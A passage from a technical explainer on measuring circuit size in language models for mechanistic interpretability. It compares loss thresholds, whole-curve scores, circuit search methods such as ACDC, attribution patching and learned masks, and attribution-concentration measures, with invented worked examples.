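The weak model's circuit passes with a task loss of about 0.61 nats, which is little better than a coin toss. The circuit may be small only because there is so little behavior to reproduce. A ranking based on a relative bar could therefore rate a model as more interpretable because it hasn't learned the task. Mueller and colleagues advise that a model should generally be able to do a task well before anyone looks for the mechanism behind it.

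A third kind of bar limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the full model's. With p(t) for the full model's probability of token t and q(t) for the circuit's, it is

KL = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)], summed over all tokens t and averaged over prompts

KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. If there are two possible answers, and the full model gives the right one a probability of 0.90 while the circuit gives it 0.99, the task loss falls from 0.11 to 0.01 nats but the KL divergence is 0.14 nats. KL divergence therefore suits a researcher who wants to explain what the model does, including its mistakes. It doesn't remove the problem with weak models, because a circuit that ignores the input can match a model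 that always splits its probability evenly.

An absolute loss threshold has the clearest meaning for comparing models, since every circuit has to do the same task equally well. The comparison is fair only if the full models have similar losses on each task and those losses are well below the threshold.

### When the size-loss curves cross

Even with an absolute bar, which model has the smaller circuits can depend on the target loss. The numbers below are invented measurements of two models' circuit sizes at three target losses.

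| Target loss (nats) | Geometric-mean probability | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 20 edges | 60 edges |
| 0.15 | 0.86 | 100 edges | 90 edges |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2,000 edges | 400 edges |

At a target loss of 0.30, model X's circuits are three times smaller than model Y's. At 0.15, their circuits are almost the same size, with Y's slightly smaller. At 0.05, Y's circuits are five times smaller than X's. A researcher who tested only one target could correctly report any of these results, depending on the target they chose.

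Curves like these could arise if model X has a small core that usually gets the right answer, and thousands of weak connections that each add a little confidence. Model Y would have a larger core and far fewer weak connections. X would then be easier to explain if a rough account of the behaviour is enough, but Y would be easier if the account must be nearly complete.

A size-loss curve, which plots measured circuit size against target loss, shows whether this is happening. Gao and colleagues plotted these curves, averaged over their tasks, for a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The sixteenfold gap held at every target, so their result for that pair does not depend on the choice of 0.15, although averaging could hide curves that cross on individual tasks.

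### Measures that use the whole curve

Mueller and colleagues also wanted to avoid a single threshold, but their purpose was to compare methods of finding circuits. A method might look good at one circuit size and bad at another, so their benchmark tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and combines the results.

The score at each size is faithfulness:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

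Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the partner prompt. C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. The value of f is 0 when the circuit's logit difference equals that of the fully ablated model, and 1 when it equals that of the full model.

With C_k for the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the edges, the two summary measures are

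CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour.

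To compare circuits made of different units, Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping some of its neurons counts as keeping the same fraction of each edge. For example, if a circuit kept 96 of the 768 neurons in a component with 100 outgoing edges, that component would count as 12.5 edges. This rule gives node circuits high edge counts. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, one gradient-based method had a CMD of 0.03 when it selected edges and 0.38 when it selected nodes. Most results concern links between whole heads and MLP blocks, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that these units are coarser than the ones in its own main experiments.

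Both measures avoid the choice of threshold and reward methods that find good circuits at many sizes, but their values still depend on the ablation. Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit by patching from partner prompts. Circuits found with the same kind of patching did best, as they had expected, because the search matched the test. With the gradient-based method above, the CMD was 0.03 for those circuits, 0.29 for circuits found with mean ablation and 0.30 for circuits found with optimal ablation. The result is only weak evidence against Li and Janson's full optimal ablation method, because Mueller and colleagues saved computation by fitting the constants before the search instead of during it.

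A method can have a high CPR even if its circuits behave differently from the full model. If the circuits matched the model at every size, the CPR would be 1. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, reported values from 1.06 to 5.6 on the public test sets. The highest came from Gemma 2 2B on indirect object identification, where the circuits recovered, on average over all sizes, more than five times the full model's logit difference. A circuit can do this by leaving out parts of the model that push against the right answer.

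CMD penalises such circuits, but its standard procedure ranks edges by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful. A small circuit may therefore include strong harmful edges but not yet the helpful ones that balance them. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method gets a worse CMD for correctly identifying harmful components. Nikankin and colleagues saw the same problem and reduced it by reserving a share of each circuit for helpful edges. The standard procedure for CPR ranks edges from most helpful to most harmful, so a method's CPR and CMD may describe two different sets of circuits.

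The larger problem for studying very small circuits is that both integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of k. Circuits with less than 1% of the model's edges determine only a hundredth of the score, while those with more than half determine half of it. The 68-edge circuit that Conmy and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has about 0.2% of the edges in its graph. Suppose one method finds a perfect circuit with 0.1% of the edges and another needs 1%, and that both recover nothing below those sizes. Their CMDs are 0.001 and 0.01, so a tenfold difference in circuit size changes the score by only 0.009.

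CPR and CMD are therefore poor tools for ranking models by circuit size. They also measure size as a proportion of each model's own edges, which can reverse a ranking based on counts, as it did for two Pythia models. A better summary for two models is the geometric mean of their size ratio over a range of target losses. For the invented models above, the ratios of X's size to Y's are 0.33, 1.11 and 5, and their geometric mean is 1.23. That mean makes Y's circuits look modestly smaller overall, but doesn't show that X's are a third the size of Y's at the loosest target.

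## Search for the smallest circuit

Once researchers have fixed the behaviour, the units, the ablation and the target loss, the minimal circuit size S(ε) is a definite number, but they still have to find a circuit close to that size. All practical search methods use shortcuts, and two methods applied to the same model and task can return circuits whose sizes differ by a factor of two or more.

### Why exact search is out of reach

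Testing every subset of nodes, from smallest to largest, is sure to find the smallest circuit, but each extra node doubles the number of subsets. Twenty nodes have about a million subsets, and the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small have about 9 × 10⁴⁶. For the model's 36,864 MLP neurons, the number of subsets has more than 11,000 digits.

A search problem can be easy even when it has a huge number of candidates. A navigation program, for example, quickly finds the shortest route between two cities because it can rule out most routes without checking each one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined whether circuit search allows a similar shortcut. They studied standalone MLPs, with single neurons as the units. In one version of the problem, the searcher gets a network, one input and a number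 u, and has to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on that input, or report that none exists.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. A fast algorithm for every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast solutions to many famous problems for which nobody has found one. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Many versions are also hard to approximate, so no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within any chosen percentage of it. These results depend on standard conjectures in computer science, such as P ≠ NP.

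The proofs show that some networks are hard to search in the worst case, but trained networks might have regularities that make them easier. The proofs also require an exact match on one input, while most circuit comparisons use a low average loss over many prompts. Still, the results make it unlikely that anyone will find a fast method that works for every network, and they explain why published circuit sizes have no margin of error.

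Adolfi and colleagues found some easier problems. A fast algorithm can find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works and contains at least one known part whose removal would break it. But this circuit can contain any number of useless parts, so its size is a poor estimate of the minimum.

### A model with duplicate parts

A hypothetical model with three parts is small enough to check completely, and it shows where the usual shortcuts fail. Parts A and B are duplicates, and part C slightly increases the model's confidence.

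| Parts kept | Task loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.05 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.10 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.10 |
| C alone | 0.69 |
| None | 0.69 |

At a target loss of 0.15, the smallest circuit is A alone or B alone, so the minimal size is 1.

Real models have near-duplicates too, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues found another case in a weight-sparse model's circuit for counting nested brackets, where two successive attention layers wrote closely matching signals to the same residual channel. They removed the later layer by hand and scaled up the earlier layer's signal to compensate. Their search could not have scaled the signal, because it can only keep or delete a node.

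### Searches with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and match each to an algorithm. In the table below, n is the number of parts, and a test checks whether one candidate circuit works.

| Grade | Meaning | Search that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one particular part breaks the circuit | Binary search, about log n tests |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Repeated passes of one-at-a-time removal, up to about n² tests |
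| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | One pass of one-at-a-time removal, n tests, under a condition called monotonicity |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | A search through "blocking sets", under the same condition; very slow in the worst case |

Only a cardinally minimal circuit has size S(ε). Monotonicity means that adding parts to a working circuit never stops it from working. A target on task loss does not guarantee this, because a model can contain parts that make the right answer less likely, and adding one can raise the loss above the target. Hadad and colleagues show that monotonicity can hold under a much stricter standard. This standard requires the circuit to stay close to the full network over a continuous region of inputs, and for every replacement value that a suitable region of inputs can produce.

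A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal makes the model fail. If monotonicity holds, every working circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest selection of parts that does so is the smallest circuit. In the three-part model, no single removal raises the loss above 0.15, so there are no blocking sets of size one. Removing A and B together raises the loss to 0.69, so {A, B} is a blocking set. The smallest selection that includes a part from this set is either A alone or B alone. The algorithm tests one of these circuits and, because it works, stops with the true minimum.

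The method is useful even when it stops early, because the size of its current selection is a lower bound on the minimum. The difference between this bound and the upper bound from an ordinary search shows how far the measured size could be from the true minimum.

Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on small image classifiers, with neurons or image filters as the units. In some runs, removing units one at a time gave a circuit the same size as the lower bound, which proves that it was the smallest possible. One pass of removal took between 3 and 90 minutes on average when a verification program certified each step, compared with less than a second when the search only checked sampled inputs. The certified circuits had about 5 to 66 units. Current verification programs can't handle large language models, so researchers who compare transformers rely on methods without such guarantees.

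### Ranking by attribution

A simple approach is to ablate each part on its own, rank the parts by how much the loss rises, and keep the top k. The researcher then increases k until the circuit reaches the target.

This search returns too large a circuit on the three-part model. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other does the same job. Removing C raises the loss by 0.05, so C ranks first. C alone fails, with a loss of 0.69, so the search adds A or B and returns a circuit of two parts, twice the minimum. With ten minor parts like C instead of one, the search would keep all ten before adding A or B.

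Separate ablations are also slow, since each part needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Its edges are links between components. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂x

where a is u's output on the prompt, a′ is its output on the partner prompt, x is the input to v, and L is the loss or another measure of performance. The gradient ∂L/∂x describes how L responds to a very small change in v's input, and the formula assumes that L keeps responding at the same rate when the change is large. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), object that this estimate is often inaccurate and that it ignores which other edges are present.

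A variant called EAP-IG (integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the partner prompt and the real one. It handles curved responses better, and it had the best scores on most models and tasks in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. It may also help with duplicates, because A and B are both partly active at the intermediate points and so may both receive credit. A ranking would then put one of them first but the other second, so at the stricter target of 0.07, where the minimum is A and C, it would keep all three parts.

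Two attribution methods can disagree about most of a circuit, and scores also depend on the sample of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten resampled sets of prompts. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some sets and a negative score on others, so the scores don't show whether those edges help or hurt the model.

The k highest-scoring edges may not form a connected path from input to output, so choosing edges is a separate step from scoring them. The usual procedure starts at the output and works backwards, adding the best-scoring edges that feed the components already in the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues replaced it with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of at most k edges with the highest total score. The new selections had much higher total scores, but the circuits were only slightly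 more faithful, which suggests that the method's main weakness is the scores rather than the selection procedure.

### Removing parts one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), tests the effect of actually removing edges. It goes through them one at a time, starting from the output, and temporarily replaces each edge's value with the value it takes on another input. If the chosen metric worsens by less than a threshold τ, the algorithm makes the removal permanent. Otherwise it restores the edge. It therefore tests each edge with all earlier permanent removals in place.

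This solves the problem with duplicates. In the three-part model, suppose the search first removes A without raising the loss. Removing B would then raise the loss to 0.69, so B stays. Removing C raises the loss by 0.05. If τ is 0.06, the search removes C and returns B alone. If τ is 0.01, it keeps C and returns a two-part circuit, although B alone would meet the target.

The threshold applies to each removal and does not limit the total loss. A thousand removals that each raise the loss by 0.001 nats raise it by 1 nat in total. To measure circuit size at a fixed target loss, a researcher has to run the search with several thresholds and check which circuits meet the target. The order of the tests also affects the result, since removing one part early can make a part tested later essential.

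The number of tests grows with the number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges between components in Code Llama-13B, a language model for programming. At one test per second, checking each edge once would take about 45 days.

### Learning all the switches together

A third approach treats the mask, the set of on/off switches for the nodes or edges, as something to train. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the switches to lower an objective of the form

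task loss + c × number of parts kept

The coefficient c is the penalty for each part kept. In the three-part model, the penalised loss is 0.10 + c for A alone, 0.05 + 2c for A and C together, and 0.69 for the empty circuit. A alone has the lowest penalised loss when c is between 0.05 and 0.59. Below 0.05 the search should keep C as well, and above 0.59 it should delete everything. A poor choice of c can therefore give the wrong circuit even if the optimisation works perfectly.

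Gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly, but a switch is either on or off. Cao, Sanh and Rush, whose method later researchers call subnetwork probing, trained a smooth stand-in for the switches. A common choice for this stand-in is the hard-concrete distribution. For each switch, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 from a distribution with a trainable centre, stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The result is often exactly 0 or 1, and a simple formula gives the probability that it is not 0. Gradient descent can reduce the sum of these probabilities, which stands in for the number of parts kept. After training, the program turns each switch fully on or off.

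### The pruning algorithm of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues also learn a mask over nodes, but each switch in the mask is either fully on or fully off during training. They run the following procedure separately for each model and task.

1. They place switches at four kinds of site: after the normalisation step at the start of each attention or MLP block (residual reads), at the end of each block just before its output joins the residual stream (residual writes), after the MLP's activation function (neurons), and after each head's queries, keys and values (attention channels).
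2. Every node gets a parameter m between −1 and 1, which starts at a random value. With the default settings the values centre on 0.1 with a spread of 0.01, so practically every node begins switched on.
3. In each training step, a Heaviside step function turns m into a switch. A node with a positive m keeps its activation, and any other node gets its mean activation over the pretraining data.
4. The step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its true gradient is useless. For the backward pass, they substitute the gradient of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. This surrogate gradient is biased, but it lets the training signal reach nodes on both sides of the jump, so a node that is off can come back on.
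5. The optimiser adjusts the parameters to lower the task loss plus a coefficient times k, the number of nodes kept. Each step uses 64 pairs of prompts. The coefficient starts at 0.0001, which means that a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.0001 nats.
6. After training, they use bisection to find the k that exactly meets the target loss. This means repeatedly halving the range of possible values, presumably with the nodes ranked by their learned parameters. The result sometimes differs a lot from the k at which training ended.
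7. They fit a scale and a shift to the pruned model's logits, because pruned models are often too confident or not confident enough.
8. They repeat the search with different settings for its eight hyperparameters, including the coefficient on k, the learning rate and the steepness of the sigmoid. A tuning program proposes 8 settings at a time for 32 rounds, which makes 256 runs for each model and task.

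Step 7 can shrink a circuit without changing its mechanism. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a logit 1.0 higher than the wrong one on every prompt, and no other answer is plausible. The right answer has a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 nats, well above the target. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the same circuit now meets the target. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this correction is sound in general. It seems reasonable when pruning has weakened the answer evenly across prompts, but it makes the target easier to reach.

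Step 8 matters even more, because the first rounds of tuning generally gave poor circuits and the results improved a lot towards the end. The procedure needs 5,120 runs per model for the full set of 20 tasks. Anyone who repeats the measurement with only a few runs will probably report larger circuits, even on the same model.

### Minimising nodes but counting edges

The search minimises the number of nodes, but Gao and colleagues' main measure counts edges (single weights), and the circuit with the fewest nodes may not have the fewest edges. Suppose one circuit has 10 nodes and 40 edges, and another has 12 nodes and 15 edges, with equal loss. The search would select the first, although the second would score much better on the main measure. Gao and colleagues write that pruning edges directly would be ideal and that they pruned nodes because it was computationally simpler.

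The mismatch may affect dense and sparse models differently. If an MLP circuit reads from 10 channels and writes to 10, an unnecessary neuron that the search leaves in a dense model connects to nearly all 20 channels and adds about 20 edges to the count. In a weight-sparse model, a leftover neuron might add only one or two edges. Since the search often leaves removable nodes behind, this difference could account for some of the measured gap between dense and sparse models, though the size of the effect is unknown.

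Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, learns masks over edges instead. Its edges are links between components. In an ordinary transformer every component reads the same sum of earlier outputs, so there's no way to remove one link and leave the others alone. They therefore rewrite the model to keep a separate record of each earlier output. The input to component i then becomes

Σ [ z(j,i) · y(j) + (1 − z(j,i)) · y′(j) ], summed over all earlier components j

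where y(j) is component j's output on the real prompt, y′(j) is its output on the partner prompt, and z(j,i) is the switch for that link. During training the switches can take any value between 0 and 1, and afterwards the method rounds them to one or the other. The search aims for a chosen proportion of removed edges and makes the circuit's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. To measure size at a fixed loss, a researcher would have to repeat it at several proportions.

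Edge Pruning scales much better than removing edges one at a time. In Code Llama-13B, it found circuits with about 0.04% of the edges (roughly 1,500) that matched the full model's performance on evaluating logical expressions. It also perfectly recovered the known circuits in two small transformers compiled from programs.

### How much the method changes the size

Gao and colleagues compared their learned masks with a ranking of nodes by gradient attribution. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss. They also tried a smooth mask similar to Cao and colleagues', but it did no better than Gao and colleagues' own method.

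Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small. On a version of indirect object identification with varied sentence templates, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges as Edge Pruning to match the full model's predictions equally well.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) learned masks over whole blocks, attention heads and single neurons in one search. It compared the results with EAP, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, which learns masks over both links and individual weights. The table shows the share of each kind of part that the searches removed from GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Edges are again links between components, and neurons are those in the hidden layer of the MLP blocks.

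| Search | Edges removed | Heads removed | MLP neurons removed | Circuit's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 96.7% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 94.8% | 43.1% | 0% | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 98.5% | 59.0% | 0% | 93.1% |
| Node masks | 93.7% | 76.4% | 73.6% | 95.8% |

The node masks removed the smallest share of edges and the largest share of heads and neurons. This is partly due to how Haider and colleagues converted between edge and node counts. They counted a node as removed from an edge circuit only if it had lost all its connections, and they assumed that the nodes left in their own circuits were fully connected. The circuits also did not meet a common standard. The EAP circuit never preferred the right name, so its small number of edges means little, and DiscoGP replaced removed parts with zeros while the other methods used partner prompts.

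Haider and colleagues then pruned edges within the circuits that their node search had found. On indirect object identification, this reduced the remaining edges from 6.6% of the total to 2.9%, a factor of 2.3. On a task about matching pronouns to names, it reduced them from 4.8% to 1.2%, a factor of 4. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1% on the first task but rose from 93.4% to 97.6% on the second, so lower accuracy can't explain the second reduction. A circuit that looks small after a node search can therefore still contain several times as many edges as necessary.

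These factors come from dense models and from links between components, so they don't carry over directly to Gao and colleagues' counts of weights. But they suggest that the choice of search can matter as much as many of the differences between models that researchers want to measure.

### What a fair comparison needs

Let r be the measured circuit size divided by the true minimum, so that r is 1 for a perfect search and larger for any other. For a dense and a sparse model,

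measured ratio = true ratio × (r_dense / r_sparse)

If the search returns circuits that are too large by the same factor on both models, the measured ratio is still correct. For a true ratio of 4 to be measured as 16, that factor would have to be four times as large on the dense model as on the sparse one. This is possible, since edge pruning alone shrank the circuit by a factor of 4 on one of Haider and colleagues' tasks, but the same method would have to perform very unevenly across the two models.

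Both models need the same search, including the same rules for fitting the logits and counting the edges. The errors in the measured circuit sizes can still differ, because a search method can suit one kind of model better. Repeating the comparison with a different kind of search, such as one that masks edges instead of nodes, helps check for this. If the ratio of circuit sizes stays about the same, it is less likely to come from the search.

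Both models also need equal tuning effort. Gao and colleagues use 256 runs for each model and task, but that may be enough for one model and too few for the other, especially if the starting settings suit one better. Plotting the smallest circuit found so far against the number of runs would show this. If the dense model's curve is still falling at run 256 while the sparse model's has levelled off, the measured ratio is too high.

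Tuning time limits which searches are practical. Haider and colleagues timed one search at 21 seconds with EAP, about 6 minutes with node masks and 46 minutes with Edge Pruning. At those speeds, 256 consecutive runs for a single task would take more than eight days with Edge Pruning and about one day with node masks.

Finally, researchers should run the search with several random seeds on each model, because a learned mask depends on its random starting values. Haider and colleagues ran their search with five seeds on indirect object identification in Llama 3.2 1B and found circuits that were highly consistent in performance, in which heads they kept and in how much of each layer was removed. Other searches may be less stable, and circuits of the same size from different seeds can behave differently. Researchers should also train each type of model with several seeds. If they compare only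 one dense model with one sparse model, they can't tell whether a difference in circuit size comes from the training method or from chance differences between training runs.

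## Read how the effect of ablation concentrates on a few parts

A learned mask takes many training runs, so researchers often use a measurement that takes less compute. They rank the parts by the effect of ablating each one alone and count how many of the top parts account for 90% of the behaviour. This number, k90, is lower when the behaviour depends mostly on a few parts than when it is spread across hundreds.

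### Two ways to reach 90%

Let m be a measure of performance such as the logit difference, and m(N) its value for the full model. The effect of part i is

e(i) = m(N) − m(N without part i)

With the n parts numbered from the largest effect to the smallest, there are two ways to draw a cumulative curve. One adds up the individual effects:

A(k) = [e(1) + … + e(k)] / [e(1) + … + e(n)]

The other keeps the top k parts, ablates all the others together, and measures what is left:

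F(k) = m(top k parts only) / m(N)

On either curve, k90 is the smallest k that reaches 0.9.

The curves agree when the parts' contributions add. If five parts contribute 2.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a logit difference of 4.0, both curves reach 50%, 75% and 90% with the first three parts, so k90 is 3. The curves disagree when parts depend on each other. If a model needs all ten of its parts, removing any one lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 0. Each part then has an effect of 4.0, so nine parts make up 90% of the summed effects, but a circuit of those nine has a logit difference of 0.

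Only the kept curve, F, comes from running circuits, so only its k90 is a measured circuit size. The k90 of the summed curve, A, measures how unevenly the scores are distributed, and it can be smaller or larger than the smallest working circuit.

### A model retrained to use fewer attention links

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) used both curves to test whether sparser attention simplifies a model's circuits. They took two trained models, GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B (an open language model with 7 billion parameters), and trained them further with a gate on each pair of tokens in every attention head. Each gate opens with a probability that depends on how well the two tokens' query and key vectors match, and a closed gate sets the attention between the two tokens to exactly zero.

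The extra training fixes capability in advance by setting a target pretraining loss τ, then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss at or below τ. The program increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is below the target and reduces it when the loss is above.

| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before (nats) | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
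| Loss after | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Attention edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

An edge here is a link between two tokens within one head. On a 64-token sequence, the length used for GPT-2, a head has 2,080 possible links, so keeping 0.22% of them leaves about five. The sparse OLMo model scored about as well as the original on a range of standard benchmarks.

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues scored each head or edge by patching between paired prompts and measuring the change in logit difference, then found k90 on the kept curve. On a prompt that required copying earlier text, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 of its 144 heads and the original needed 61. In each of the 9 heads, every token attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

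The copying prompt gives an unusually favorable ratio, almost 7 to 1. Draye and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on indirect object identification and on completing a year with a larger number, and OLMo on a longer version of the first task and on filling in a function's documentation. On these tasks the sparse models' circuits were 1.4 to 4.5 times smaller in heads and 5.4 to 97 times smaller in edges, though some of the reduction in edges results directly from closing the gates.

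Three choices in the procedure affect how far these ratios can be trusted. One is that Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation on each model and reported the smaller circuit. The sparse model's count may therefore come from one kind of ablation and the original's from the other. Separate ratios for zero and mean ablation would be easier to interpret.

Draye and colleagues also ranked the parts separately for each prompt in their main results, so their circuits can be smaller than ones that have to work for a whole task. When they repeated the measurement with a single ranking for each task, the sparse models still tended to have smaller circuits.

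The last choice is the baseline. Draye and colleagues compared each sparse model with the original model before the extra training, so the sparse models had hundreds of thousands more training steps. Training the originals further without the gates would have shown how much of the change comes from sparsity. The extra training alone seems unlikely to explain a 97-fold reduction, but it could matter for a 1.4-fold one. For a separate test on long texts, they did train dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the same data, and the two retrieved hidden information almost equally well.

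For a finer analysis, Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on each version of GPT-2. This second network approximates the MLP blocks with learned features, each of which can write to several later layers. An attribution graph then shows how strongly the features influence one another on a given prompt. Influence between features at different tokens passes through attention heads. To find out how many heads carry this influence, they scored each head by how much of it disappeared when they blocked the paths through that head. They did the same for each key–query pair, which is one token attending to another within a head.

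Averaged over the connections in ten graphs, the sparse model reached 90% of the summed scores with 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original model. In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The calculation also took several minutes per graph instead of several hours, because a closed link has a score of exactly zero and needs no computation.

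These figures come from the summed curve. Draye and colleagues computed the scores in a linear approximation of the model, which removes many of the interactions that make summing unreliable. Some overlap remains because a path through two heads counts towards both. The ratios therefore show that fewer heads carry each connection, but they don't show that those heads alone would reproduce the behaviour.

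Barez and colleagues take the study as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise, but removing noise doesn't fully explain the result. It should have left the important heads mostly the same, and on two tasks only 40% to 50% of GPT-2's top heads were the same before and after the training. Draye and colleagues conclude that the training reorganised the computation as well as removing unimportant links. The small circuit therefore describes the new model, and a researcher can't assume that the original GPT-2 works the same way.

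### Backups, interactions and effects that cancel

Both curves start from ablating one part at a time, which gives duplicate parts a score of zero. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, a later part works only if all of its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, the inputs' contributions add up. When a two-input gate contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, the score of one input depends on the direction of the test.

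| Gate | Drop when one input is removed from the full model | Gain when one input is restored to a fully ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 2.0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 2.0 |
| ADDER, equal inputs | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A model could have a logit difference of 4.0, half from an AND gate with inputs P1 and P2 and half from an OR gate with inputs R1 and R2. Ablating P1 or P2 alone lowers the logit difference by 2.0, while ablating R1 or R2 alone has no effect. P1 and P2 therefore account for the entire total on the summed curve, and k90 is 2. But keeping only those two parts preserves half of the logit difference. The smallest circuit that reaches 90% also needs R1 or R2, so it has three parts.

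The third would be hard to find with a ranking. If the model also has 98 parts that do nothing, R1 and R2 are tied with them at zero, and the search would add this group in an arbitrary order. It would add about 34 on average before it reached R1 or R2, so k90 would be about 36. Hidden backups can therefore make a model look more concentrated than it really is when measured by the summed curve, and much less concentrated when measured by the kept curve.

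Chen, Yang and colleagues propose searching in both directions and comparing the results. An edge (a link between components) that appears only in the removal search belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the restoration search belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both belongs to an ADDER gate. This works only if the two searches are equally strict, because otherwise some ADDER edges are misclassified.

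*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes two ways a model can have a spare cause. In overdetermination, both parts are active and either would be enough. In preemption, the second part takes over only when the first is gone, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Preemption is easier to detect, since a researcher can ablate the known parts and check whether new ones start to matter. Detecting overdetermination may require searching over sets of parts, the compute-heavy step that the ranking was meant to avoid.

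Such compensation extends well beyond one circuit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual heads in several models, across ordinary pretraining text. The amount of repair was noisy and varied from head to head, so it can change the ranking as well as the scores.

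Adding up the effects of removing components one at a time can give a poor estimate of the effect of removing them together. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did well at indirect object identification, except when they removed the first block. When they removed all eleven later blocks together, the model could not do the task.

Effects can also cancel. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the score of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them and found that it lowers a token's score when earlier parts of the model predict that token and the token has already appeared in the text. This keeps the model from being overconfident. It also produces some of the self-repair, because when an ablation removes the part that copies the name, the head no longer lowers the name's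 score. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this explains 39% of self-repair on a narrow task.

Suppose a copying head adds 3.0 to the logit difference and a suppressing head takes away a third of whatever the copying head adds, which leaves 2.0. Removing the copying head lowers the logit difference by 2.0, not 3.0, and removing the suppressing head raises it by 1.0. The signed effects sum to 1.0, so the copying head seems to account for 200% of the total. A circuit of the copying head alone has 150% of the full model's logit difference. Some studies use absolute values, which keeps the summed curve from exceeding 100% but counts the suppressing head as if it helped. Anyone comparing networks by k90 should therefore report how they treat negative effects.

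### When most parts score zero

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) pruned features from existing cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 2,000 prompts for indirect object identification and a second task about function documentation. On an average prompt, about 5,190 features were active in Gemma and 4,188 in Llama, counting a feature once for each token where it was active. Replacing one feature at a time had a nonzero effect for only about 185 of them in Gemma (4%) and 255 in Llama (6%). The rest tied at zero, so their order in the ranking was effectively random.

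They compared this ranking with one based on gradients, which gives graded scores even to features whose removal changes nothing. The table shows the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit on indirect object identification, where lower is better.

| Features kept | Gemma, single ablations | Gemma, gradients | Llama, single ablations | Llama, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
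| 200 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| 800 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 1.13 | 0.22 |
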